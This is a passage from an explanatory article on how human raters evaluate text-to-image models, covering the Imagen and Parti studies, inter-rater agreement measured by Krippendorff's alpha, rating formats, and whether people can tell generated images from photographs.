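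Raters worked through batches of 50 images with control questions mixed in. Saharia and colleagues kept only the raters who answered at least 80% of the controls correctly, which left 73 ratings per image for photorealism and 51 for alignment. These controls filter out people who click at random, but they don't remove differences in taste.

Raters chose Imagen's picture over the photograph 39.5% of the time. When the team left out captions that mentioned people, the figure rose to 43.9%, and they concluded that Imagen was worse at drawing people realistically. (These percentages come from the table in the paper. In the text they are 39.2% and 43.6%, and there is no explanation for the difference.)

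Raters judged Imagen's picture more real than the photograph in 39.5% of pairs, but that isn't the share of Imagen's pictures that pass for real. Raters would produce the same figure if they spotted the photograph in 21% of pairs and guessed on the other 79%, or if they all agreed that Imagen's picture looked more real in 39.5% of pairs and less real in the rest. They also saw the pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, a quarter of Imagen's full width, which makes faults in skin or hands easier to miss.

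Imagen scored 91.4 on alignment and the photographs scored 91.9. An average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A score of 91.4 could mean that about 83% of answers were "yes" and 17% "somewhat", or that 91.4% were "yes" and the rest "no". Users would probably mind the second pattern more.

### Imagen on DrawBench

In the DrawBench study, raters saw two sets of eight pictures for each prompt, one set from each model, and judged which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption. For each question, they could choose set A, set B or "I am indifferent". Saharia and colleagues ran each of the 11 categories as a separate study with 25 raters, 275 in all. This time they excluded nobody, partly to save time and partly because they thought the task was straightforward.

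Skipping the filter probably did little to help Imagen, because careless answers usually move a result towards an even split and so would shrink a real lead. However, a rater who always clicks on the same side could bias the result if one model's pictures are always on that side. Neither launch paper mentions shuffling the order.

Pooling all the categories, raters favoured Imagen over each of its four rivals on both questions. The rivals were DALL-E 2, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and an older method that uses CLIP to steer an image generator. The overall preference rates appear only as bars on a chart, without exact percentages. Counting categories gives more to work with:

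| Rival | Categories where raters preferred Imagen on alignment | Categories where raters preferred Imagen on fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| GLIDE | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

If two models were equally good and each category were a coin toss, a given model would win all 11 categories about once in 2,048 tries, and seven or more about 27% of the time. The fidelity result against DALL-E 2 is therefore much stronger evidence than the alignment result. This calculation slightly understates Imagen's alignment result, because the seven are categories in which raters "clearly" preferred it, and some of the other four may have been close to ties.

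### Why extra raters add less than they seem to

With about 18 prompts in a category and 25 raters, there could be up to 450 judgements per category on each question. If they were all independent, the margin of error would be about ±4.6 points. But judgements of the same prompt are not independent. If the prompt is "A blue colored dog" and one model draws blue dogs while the other draws brown ones, all 25 raters will prefer the blue dogs. Their answers firmly establish which model won on that prompt but provide almost no evidence about how the models would do with a green horse.

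Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective number of judgements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of judgements, $m$ is the number per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (identical). The DrawBench study did not report $\rho$. If it were 0.3, the 450 judgements would be equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the margin would be ±13 points. If it were 1, they would be equivalent to 18, one per prompt, with a margin of ±23. A lead in a single DrawBench category therefore has to be large to mean much.

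The same reasoning applies to the COCO study. The ±0.75 margin on the table's 39.5% is close to what one gets by treating all 14,600 ratings as independent. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the margin would be nearer ±3.8. The preference for photographs would still be clear, but the 4.4-point gain from excluding images of people would be less certain.

The number of prompts needed depends on how close the models are. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of four models on 1,000 COCO captions, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. With few captions, the order of the models often changed by chance. The researchers say in one passage that consistent conclusions need more than 100 captions, and in another that they need more than 500. DrawBench as a whole meets the lower figure, but none of its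 categories comes near it.

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, raters gave Stable Diffusion better fidelity scores than GLIDE on both DrawBench and PartiPrompts, but the difference was statistically significant only on PartiPrompts. Sample size is only part of the explanation. The study used 1,337 prompts from PartiPrompts and 200 from DrawBench, but the gap was also larger on PartiPrompts, at 0.34 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.20 on DrawBench.

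### Changing only the text encoder

Imagen and DALL-E 2 differ in training data, size and many other respects, so when raters prefer one, we can't tell which difference mattered. In the encoder test described earlier, Saharia and colleagues changed little besides the text encoder. DrawBench raters preferred T5-XXL to CLIP, although the two had similar automatic scores on COCO.

This comparison is better evidence than the contest with DALL-E 2, because Google built both models and far fewer things differed between them. It still doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that language models encode complicated prompts better than encoders trained on image-caption pairs. The advantage could come from training on text alone, from size, or from both. T5-XXL has 4.6 billion parameters, and Saharia and colleagues note that language models are generally much larger than the text encoders in image-text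 models. They also found that bigger versions of T5 gave better pictures than smaller ones. Whichever explanation is right, someone building an image model in 2022 had reason to use a large language model as the text encoder.

### How Parti's raters voted

In Google's Parti study, a month after Imagen's, raters again compared pairs of pictures. Yu and colleagues removed the models' names and randomized which picture appeared on the left. The percentages quoted earlier for Parti are the shares of pairs in which at least three of the five raters chose its picture.

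Majority voting exaggerates a lead. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring model A, A will win about 68% of the pairs. Parti's percentages are therefore not comparable with DALL-E 2's, which count single judgements. Yu and colleagues partly made up for this by also charting how many pairs were decided 5–0, 4–1 and so on.

Yu and colleagues had raters compare Parti with the image search, the smaller Parti and XMC-GAN, an older model trained on COCO, but not with DALL-E 2 or Imagen. They chose XMC-GAN because it had the best FID of the publicly available models with pictures for the same captions. Across 1,000 captions, Parti beat XMC-GAN in 91.7% of pairs on realism and 90.5% on match to the caption. In most of the pairs it lost on realism, Parti had produced a cartoon or illustration instead of a photograph. The 20-billion-parameter Parti also beat the 3-billion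 one on realism for 56.8% of PartiPrompts, a smaller lead than it had on match.

Researchers still use this format. In *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on an image-editing method, raters see two edited pictures side by side and choose the better one or declare a tie. The researchers put their own method's picture first in odd-numbered cases and the rival's first in even-numbered ones, so that a rater's habit of clicking on one side would not favour either method.

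### Developers as testers

The timing of the DrawBench study is awkward because Ramesh and colleagues had already published DALL-E 2's weaknesses in April 2022, including its trouble giving each object the right colour and its garbled writing. Saharia and colleagues submitted the Imagen paper on 23 May, with a new prompt suite that had categories for colours and for writing. Both are among the categories where Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2 was largest, along with those named Positional, DALL-E and Description. Saharia and colleagues noted this connection themselves.

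The choice of categories need not reflect bad faith, since a team that has built its model around a strong language encoder will naturally think of prompts that need one. Users also want correct colours and legible signs, and a suite that left these out because DALL-E 2 handled them poorly would have been worse. The comparison with GLIDE is reassuring, because GLIDE was better than DALL-E 2 at colours and Imagen still beat it on alignment in eight categories. But the choice of categories does affect the overall score. Nobody has established that rendering text should carry as much weight as counting objects, or that 11 equal categories reflect what people ask for. A suite by OpenAI might well have included a test of variety, where DALL-E 2 was strong.

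A preference also measures only relative quality. Otani and colleagues point out that an image can win because it is good or because the baseline is weak. They concede that comparisons are easier for raters and tend to give more consistent answers, but a win over a 2022 model is of little use once that model is out of date. In DrawBench's Conflicting category, Saharia and colleagues observed that both Imagen and DALL-E 2 struggled with prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut", so a rater may have preferred one model's images when neither set matched the prompt.

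The DrawBench question does not define "quality". For the prompt "A medieval painting of the wifi not working", one rater could reward convincing brushwork and another a sharp image. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other more when asked whether a picture looked AI-generated or real than when asked to rate its "quality".

Image quality can also influence how well raters think a picture matches its prompt. Nichol and colleagues ran GLIDE's pictures through the compression step that made DALL-E's pictures blurry, and asked raters to compare the two models again. GLIDE's share of wins fell from 89% to 72% on photorealism, and from 71% to 63% on caption match. Some of the drop in caption match may be legitimate, since blurring can smear small objects and writing, but raters probably also judged sharp pictures to be more accurate partly because they were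 sharp. Raters preferred Imagen's fidelity to DALL-E 2's in every category, so image quality may also explain part of Imagen's lead on alignment.

Google's comparison also had several strengths. The Imagen pictures were random samples, with no selection afterwards. Selection can make a large difference. In the GLIDE study, raters preferred GLIDE to the original DALL-E on caption match 83% of the time when neither model's pictures had been selected, but only 71% when CLIP had first picked out DALL-E's better attempts. Imagen's pictures involved no selection, whereas DALL-E 2 has a slight form of it built in, since its prior makes two embeddings and keeps the one closer to the caption, and each of Parti's pictures was the best of 16 according to another model. Google also showed raters eight pictures at a time, which gave them a fair idea of a model's typical output, while a single picture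 might have been unusually good. Saharia and colleagues published their prompts and got their GLIDE pictures from the GLIDE team, so they can't have weakened that rival by running it badly.

Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI also deserve some credit for choosing a strong opponent and publishing a result in which their own model lost on caption match. Compared with the model in that study, the public version of DALL-E 2 had a modified design, longer training and a larger set of training images that OpenAI had filtered for looks and safety. Google tested Imagen against the public version, so one can't combine the two studies to rank Imagen, DALL-E 2 and GLIDE on a single scale.

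The comparison was hard for others to repeat because Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo, citing the risk of misuse and problems with the training data. Surge AI compared the two models on only Scott Alexander's five prompts, far too few for a firm conclusion. DALL-E 2 was easier for outsiders to test. It had the highest human-rated alignment of 26 models in HEIM, a Stanford-led benchmark, according to *Photorealism, Bias, and Beyond*.

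## How far human ratings can be trusted

A picture that every rater scores 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5, but a new rater's score would be much easier to predict for the first picture. The average alone hides this difference, so careful studies also report inter-rater agreement, usually as Krippendorff's alpha.

### Krippendorff's alpha

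The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer, but some of those matches happen by luck. Alpha corrects for that. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the answers were unrelated to the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

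Krippendorff's smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each give ten items a 0 or a 1. Suppose the items are pictures and 1 means "looks real". This table counts the pictures that got each pair of answers:

| | Owen answers 1 | Owen answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg answers 1 | 1 picture | 1 picture |
| Meg answers 0 | 3 pictures | 5 pictures |

Meg and Owen differ on four of the ten pictures, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Their 20 answers are 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two answers drawn at random from these would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), so $D_e$ is 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. They match on 60% of the pictures, but two people who mostly answer 0 would match almost as often by chance.

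Alpha also works with more raters, missing answers and longer scales. On a five-point scale, one version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. Ratings of generated images often fall well short of that.

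Alpha depends on the pictures as well as the raters. Suppose two raters agree that nine pictures match their prompts and disagree about a tenth. Nineteen of their 20 answers are "yes", $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both 0.1, and alpha is 0. The raters may be excellent, but there was almost no variation among the pictures for them to detect. As models improve and most pictures deserve the same answer, alpha can fall without the raters getting any worse.

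### What changes the ratings

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers from 2017 to 2022, including those on GLIDE, Imagen and Parti. Only 20 used human raters, and none of those reported how much its raters agreed with each other. Of the 20, 18 gave the number of samples, 11 the number of raters and four the number of ratings per sample.

Otani and colleagues then tested how much a study's design affects its results. In a pilot, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated 200 pictures with COCO captions, half of them photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. One version of the form asked about general quality and used standard five-point labels. The other asked whether the picture looked AI-generated or real, and its alignment options described quantity more exactly. The more specific wording raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and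 from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

Part of the gain for fidelity may come from asking about realness instead of quality. A photograph of a cluttered kitchen is clearly real but not clearly high quality, and when half the pictures are photographs, a question about realness makes them easy to separate from the rest. The alignment question kept its meaning when it was reworded, so its result is better evidence that precise wording helps.

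The choice of raters mattered at least as much. Otani and colleagues ran the specific form with four pools of workers and collected three ratings per picture:

| Rater pool | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median seconds per task | Fidelity, Stable Diffusion | Fidelity, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 past tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
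| The same, plus a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Amazon's "Masters" | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Amazon gives the "Masters" badge to workers who perform well, though its criteria are unclear. Stable Diffusion's fidelity score fell from 3.81 in the loosest pool to 2.65 among Masters, while the score for photographs fell only slightly, so the gap between them doubled from 0.97 to 1.93 points. Hurried raters gave nearly everything high marks, which helps a model whose faults take a moment to notice. Every pool rated the photographs higher, but the model's score on its own gives a very different impression depending on which pool it came from.

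For their main study, Otani and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk Masters to rate four models. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment on COCO captions, but only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench. The researchers suspected that DrawBench's long, misspelled and unusual prompts made the pictures harder to judge.

The lack of real photographs in the DrawBench study is another likely cause. The COCO study included them, and they scored far above any model's pictures, which gave raters something easy to agree on. The PartiPrompts study helps to separate the two explanations because it had no photographs either. Its alpha was 0.21 for fidelity, nearly as low as DrawBench's, but 0.40 for alignment. The missing photographs probably explain much of the drop in alpha for fidelity, while DrawBench's odd prompts probably did make alignment harder to judge.

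### How many prompts, how many raters

Otani and colleagues give two figures for the number of prompts a study needs, more than 100 and more than 500, and cite the resampling experiment mentioned above for both. The figure of 100 appears in their description of the experiment. The figure of 500 appears earlier in the paper, where they criticise other researchers for using small samples. They don't explain the difference. The figure of 500 could be a slip, since they also drew 500 random samples at each size, or they may have had a stricter standard of stability in mind.

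The lower figure is better supported, but it applies only to models as far apart as these four, whose average fidelity scores each differed from the closest other model's by 0.37 to 0.53 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so telling apart models with half that difference would take about four times as many prompts.

For each of 13 captions, Otani and colleagues also collected 60 ratings of a photograph and 60 of a Stable Diffusion image. When they sampled only a few of the 60 ratings per picture, the Stable Diffusion images sometimes scored higher than the photographs on alignment. They had chosen these captions because pilot raters disagreed on them, so ordinary captions should give steadier results.

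Human ratings are not very expensive by the standards of model development. At five cents each, the 15,000 ratings in the COCO study cost about $750 before fees, and the workers finished in 30 hours.

### The form of the question

Most of the surveyed papers that used raters had them choose the best of several pictures or rank them. Only three used a numerical scale. Choosing between two pictures is easy, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from six with four models to 66 with 12. Ranking covers several models at once, but it gives the rater more to look at and doesn't show how far apart the pictures are. On an absolute scale, each picture needs only one score, and scores from separate studies are at least roughly comparable, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A checklist shows what went wrong but requires many answers per picture.

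Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested four rating formats on the same four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and a later version of Imagen. Forty raters spent 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers, all on alignment. About half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing datasets, and most of the rest were new and written to test particular skills. The alphas below are averages over the four models, or over the six pairs of models for the side-by-side format.

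| Format | The rater's task | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | mark each word of the prompt that the picture gets wrong | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Questions | answer questions that a program wrote from the prompt | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Five-point scale | rate how consistent the picture is with the prompt | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | choose the more consistent of two pictures | 0.45 | 0.55 |

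The low agreement for side-by-side choices is surprising, because many researchers choose that format for its consistency. *TIT-Score* (2025), which used 15 trained raters, compares pictures in pairs for this reason. But alpha isn't quite comparable across formats, because when two models do equally well on a prompt, there is no correct choice for raters to agree on. On the skill prompts, side-by-side agreement was highest, at 0.60, for Muse against Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best and worst of the four models. *TIT-Score* lets raters declare a tie when the choice is close. Under one of its rules, a picture wins only if at least eight raters state a preference and at least 75% of them prefer it.

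The format also changed which model came last. On the existing prompts, Imagen had the lowest average with both the five-point scale and the word-by-word format. With the question format, Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last and Imagen was close to the top. In the word-by-word format, 44% of the ratings for Imagen were "Unsure", compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts were identical, so the difference must come from the pictures or the raters. Either way, how a study counts "Unsure" ratings can affect its ranking.

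Even the more detailed formats can go wrong. For a prompt that asked for no cars, one question on the program's list was whether there were cars. Pictures that got full marks when rated word by word scored only about half on the questions. Scores for individual pictures also differed between formats. Wiles and colleagues used scores from each of the other three formats to predict side-by-side choices, and each format predicted correctly only about 70% of the time, even after they had removed the prompts on which raters disagreed most.

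Removing those prompts reduced the conflicts between formats but probably made the test easier. The existing prompts with the highest agreement averaged 54 characters, and those with the lowest averaged 173. Raters agreed about "a small bathroom with a shower and a toilet" but not about a pillow in the shape of the words "ready for the weekend". A suite limited to prompts that everybody can judge would leave out much of what people ask these models to draw.

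### Fitting the format to the fault

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* that no single rating format suits every kind of fault. In their study, six raters with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning judged pictures that three recent models generated from 30 prompts for each kind of fault.

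| What raters judged | Format | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | five-point scale | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Visual flaws | painting over the flawed areas | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Writing in the picture | yes or no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Writing in the picture | graded scale | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Writing in the picture | word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | yes or no | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
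| Landmarks, styles, named things | yes or no, with reference pictures | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | graded scale, with reference pictures | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

A finer rating format can help when raters judge the text in an image. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the model draws "OPEN OPEN 24 HOURS", a rater answering a yes-or-no question has to decide whether that is close enough. In the word-by-word format, three words are correct and one is extra, so the score is (3 − 1)/3, or 67%. The word-by-word format's improvement over the graded scale is less certain than its improvement over yes or no, because the intervals for the two finer formats overlap.

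The result for visual flaws is the most striking, but it relies on a score that measures only the share of the picture a rater paints over. Two raters who mark different areas of the same size therefore agree perfectly. Area is also a poor guide to severity, since a deformed eye can ruin a portrait and cover very few pixels. Eldesokey and colleagues also report that extreme disagreements, which they define as differences of at least 40% of the scale, fell from 62% of pictures to none. The rise in alpha is better evidence than this drop, which was almost certain because flawed areas covered less than 1% of the picture on average in their later comparison of models.

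For landmarks, artistic styles and named things, raters without reference pictures answered "Unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference pictures, that fell to 2.5%, so the raters had mostly lacked knowledge, which a study can easily supply. However, agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right, because all six may give the same wrong answer if the program that fetches the references picks the wrong building.

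### Noise or taste

If raters disagree because they are careless or can't decide between a 3 and a 4, more ratings will help. When the disagreement is random, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is roughly

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With DrawBench's alpha of 0.19 for alignment, three ratings per picture give a reliability of 0.41, and 25 would give 0.85. To make its scores more reliable, *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a set of 40,000 rated pictures, doubled the number of ratings from three to six for pictures whose scores differed by two points or more.

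Collecting more ratings doesn't settle a real difference of opinion. If half the raters give a picture 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, the average will stay near 3 after a thousand more ratings, even if nobody chose 3. Otani and colleagues found some sign of this when they collected 60 ratings per picture, as the scores for some pictures had several peaks instead of one.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, tested whether such differences are predictable. They had 15 people rate each of about 5,000 pictures from bad to excellent, and trained a model to predict each person's ratings from the picture, the prompt and information about the person. When also given a few ratings from a person not included in training, the model identified which of two pictures that person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3%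 for the best general-purpose scorer. For average ratings, its lead was smaller, at 68.0% to 67.7%. Better training data alone should have helped about as much with averages, so the model had probably learned something about individual taste, though not much.

Raters' backgrounds matter for some questions. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which asked how well pictures met cultural expectations, found that ratings differed by gender and age group. But age and gender may explain little of the disagreement between raters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters judged whether generated pictures were safe. Agreement among Millennial men was 0.26, and agreement between them and everyone else was 0.25. Generation X men agreed with each other slightly less than with other raters. A study that balances its raters by age and gender may therefore miss most of the variation between people.

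Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people applied the same written criteria to 50 pictures of guide canes, which blind people use, and agreed on only 64% of them. Some criteria were too vague, and adding a phrase such as "at least one section" would have fixed one of the problems.

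As a rough test, a disagreement between raters is probably not a matter of taste if a clearer question or a reference picture removes it. By that standard, much of the disagreement about prompt alignment and visible flaws is avoidable. Disagreement about beauty is more likely to reflect taste, so the spread of those ratings is part of the result.

Removing raters who disagree with the rest is risky for the same reason, because it raises alpha whether they were careless or just had a different view. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, excluded one rater whose scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the other raters' scores. It had set the cut-off at 0.4 in advance, and every other rater's average was above 0.5, so the rule couldn't have been chosen to improve the result. Even after the exclusion, alpha was 0.65 for gender stereotypes but only 0.37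 for disability stereotypes, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

### Reading a reported study

A human preference study should first give the exact question and answer options, because asking about "quality" and asking which picture "looks real" can produce different results. It should also report the number of prompts and the number of ratings per picture separately, because a large total of ratings may cover very few prompts. It should explain how the researchers recruited and screened raters, and how they handled ties and "Unsure" answers.

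Absolute scores mean little unless the same people also rated something familiar, such as photographs. A fidelity score of 3.8 is impressive if photographs get 4.0, but much less so if they get 4.8. Studies should report agreement between raters separately for each question, and readers should check the spread of scores before dismissing a study for a low alpha. On DrawBench, alpha for alignment was only 0.19, but Stable Diffusion averaged 3.99 while no other model averaged above 3.41, and its lead was statistically significant.

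Reporting has improved since the 2022 survey. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of long text in images, describes how it sampled its prompts, shows the rating form, hides the models' names from raters, collects three ratings per image and reports alpha. When it compares human and automatic rankings, it calculates margins of error by resampling whole prompts, so that several ratings of one prompt are not treated as independent evidence. The Imagen paper gave the wording of its questions and the number of ratings per image, but not how far its raters agreed.

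## Can people tell generated images from photographs?

A study can measure photorealism by mixing photographs with generated images, asking people which are which, and counting the mistakes. Each answer is either right or wrong, whereas raters can disagree about a picture's quality without anyone being able to show who is wrong.

Raters usually see one image at a time and have to answer "real" or "generated", with no "not sure" option. Some studies let them look for as long as they like, while others hide the image after a few seconds or less.

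### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe the answers. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of generated images that raters call generated. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of photographs that they also call generated. If $p$ is the proportion of generated images in the test, then

$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 50 generated images and 50 photographs:

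| | "Generated" answers to generated images | "Generated" answers to photographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Ben | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 of 100 |

Ana and Ben are both 60% accurate, but Ana answers "generated" for 80 of the 100 pictures. She correctly identifies 90% of the generated pictures, so a reader who saw only that figure could mistake her for an expert. Her accuracy also depends on the proportion of generated pictures in the test. If two thirds were generated, she would score 70% with the same habits, while Ben would still score 60%.

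Psychologists separate ability from habit with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. A rater with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer gets about 84% right. Ben's d′ is 0.51 and Ana's is 0.76, so Ana is a slightly better judge despite her habit.

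### HYPE

*HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation; Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard protocol for this kind of test, with a timed and an untimed version. In the timed version, each picture appears briefly, starting at half a second, followed by noise patterns to prevent an afterimage. Consistently correct answers shorten the exposure and mistakes lengthen it, until it settles near the point where the rater is right about 75% of the time. A model scores higher if people need longer exposures to judge its pictures.

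In the untimed version, each rater judges 50 generated and 50 real pictures, and the score is the percentage of mistakes. This version ranked the models in the same order as the timed one for about a sixth of the cost, roughly $60 per model with 30 raters. Zhou and colleagues told the raters that half the pictures were real and paid them two cents for each correct answer. To qualify, raters had to get at least 65% right on both real and generated pictures in an initial test. Someone guessing would pass about once in a thousand tries.

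The models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that trains against a second network trained to detect its fakes, and they did not take prompts. The best result came from StyleGAN, on faces only 64 pixels wide. Raters misjudged 50.7% of the pictures and could hardly tell the generated faces from the photographs. They answered "real" for 62.2% of the generated faces and 60.7% of the photographs.

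Zhou and colleagues call scores above 50% hyper-realism, meaning that generated pictures look more real than real ones, but StyleGAN's confidence interval ran from 48.2% to 53.1%, which includes 50%. Scores on faces did not correlate with FID. Other subjects were much harder for the models. People made errors about 20% of the time with BigGAN's lemons and only about 2% of the time with its baseball players.

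### Diffusion pictures of people

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a public website. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 people judged 149 photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. All the pictures showed people. Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs.

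Those averages leave out 68 generated pictures and four photographs that participants identified correctly more than 90% of the time, because the researchers wanted to study ambiguous cases. Even so, 34% of the participants who judged at least ten pictures got nine or more of their first ten right. About 1% would do so by guessing.

After five pictures, the site began to vary the viewing time at random. Participants recognised 72% of generated pictures when they had one second and 82% when they had 20 seconds. Accuracy on photographs rose from 72% to 77% at five seconds and then levelled off. A longer look can reveal errors in a generated picture, such as a sixth finger, but a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real. The share of generated pictures that most participants took for photographs fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds.

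Kamali and colleagues also sorted the visible faults. The three common kinds were anatomical (extra fingers, a neck that is too long), stylistic (waxy skin, cinematic lighting) and functional (slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket). Among the harder pictures, accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 64% to 65%. Extra viewing time helped most with functional faults, where accuracy rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for each of the other two kinds.

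One reason may be that people mostly look for anatomical faults. The researchers found functional faults in 59% of the harder pictures and anatomical ones in 51%, but 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned function. The comment percentages are rough because a language model sorted the comments. Garbled writing counted as a functional fault, so the figures do not show how much it alone helped people recognize generated images.

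The paper concludes that complex scenes are easier to recognise as generated, but its results only partly support this. Accuracy was 72.7% for generated portraits, 77.2% for full figures and 76.2% for posed groups, but only 73.4% for candid groups, the most complex scenes.

### Microsoft's quiz

In August 2024, Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz collected about 287,000 judgements from 12,500 people in a week. Each game had 15 pictures, and the generated ones came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and XL, Amazon Titan and GANs that generate faces. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reported an overall accuracy of 62%, which the researchers described as only slightly better than flipping a coin.

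That figure is hard to interpret because about two thirds of the pictures were generated. A player who answered "generated" every time would have scored about 68%, which is above the average, despite having a d′ of zero. The real players recognised 63% of the generated pictures and, going by the rounded totals, about 60% of the photographs, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

Players did best on pictures of people, with 65% accuracy, according to TechSpot's *Think you can tell a fake image from a real one?* The Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達 reported 59% to 61% accuracy for natural and urban landscapes. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), which used generators available at the time, also found that people recognised generated portraits better than other subjects. Roca and colleagues suggest that people's skill with faces makes small errors stand out. This is compatible with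 Kamali and colleagues' finding that portraits were the hardest pictures of people to judge. They were harder because a headshot against a blurred background offers fewer clues than a full figure.

Accuracy fell below 50% for two kinds of fake, GAN faces and inpainted photographs. Inpainting replaces one object in a real photograph and leaves most of the pixels genuine. The GAN faces fooled people even though GANs are older than diffusion models. Roca and colleagues think this is because the faces look like amateur snapshots, while people have learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of Midjourney and DALL-E images. If so, the quiz partly measured how familiar people were with each generator's style. The researchers warn against using the quiz to rank generators because they did not match the images for subject or difficulty.

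It is not clear why Microsoft's players did so much worse than Kamali and colleagues' participants in the same year. The subject matter explains little of the gap, because the players were only 65% accurate even on images of people. The inpainted pictures and GAN faces must have lowered the average, and visitors to a university's detection website may have tried harder.

### Newer generators

Results for newer models conflict, but two studies suggest that people find their images harder to recognise. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reported that US adults recognised about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% from models released since 2025. In a smaller study, *What you see is not what you get anymore* by Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 104 people classified 50 images of landscapes, architecture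 and interiors, and detection was considerably worse for the more advanced models, according to a summary in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026).

But people did well on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a large online experiment where participants judged one portrait at a time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people correctly identified 85.7% of photographs and 84.7% of portraits generated by the same two models. They recognised 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3's. Accuracy varied greatly with age, and participants in their sixties averaged only 65.9% overall, so a young sample will probably do better than a cross-section of adults. The subject matter and the choice of generators may also explain some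 of the gap between these results and those above.

Das describes a hit rate of 54% as close to chance, which is true only if people also called about 54% of photographs generated. In *DF26* (2026), a test of generated video, participants called 24.0% of real clips fake, so a perfect fake would have a hit rate of about 24%, not 50%. Clips from one generator, LTX 2.3, came very close at 25.2%. If people likewise called 24% of photographs generated, a hit rate of 54% on generated images would give a d′ of about 0.8, well above guessing.

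This table puts several results on the same scale. The d′ values are approximate because they come from pooled rates.

| Generated material | Source | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN faces, 64 pixels wide | Zhou and colleagues | 37.8% | 39.3% | −0.04 |
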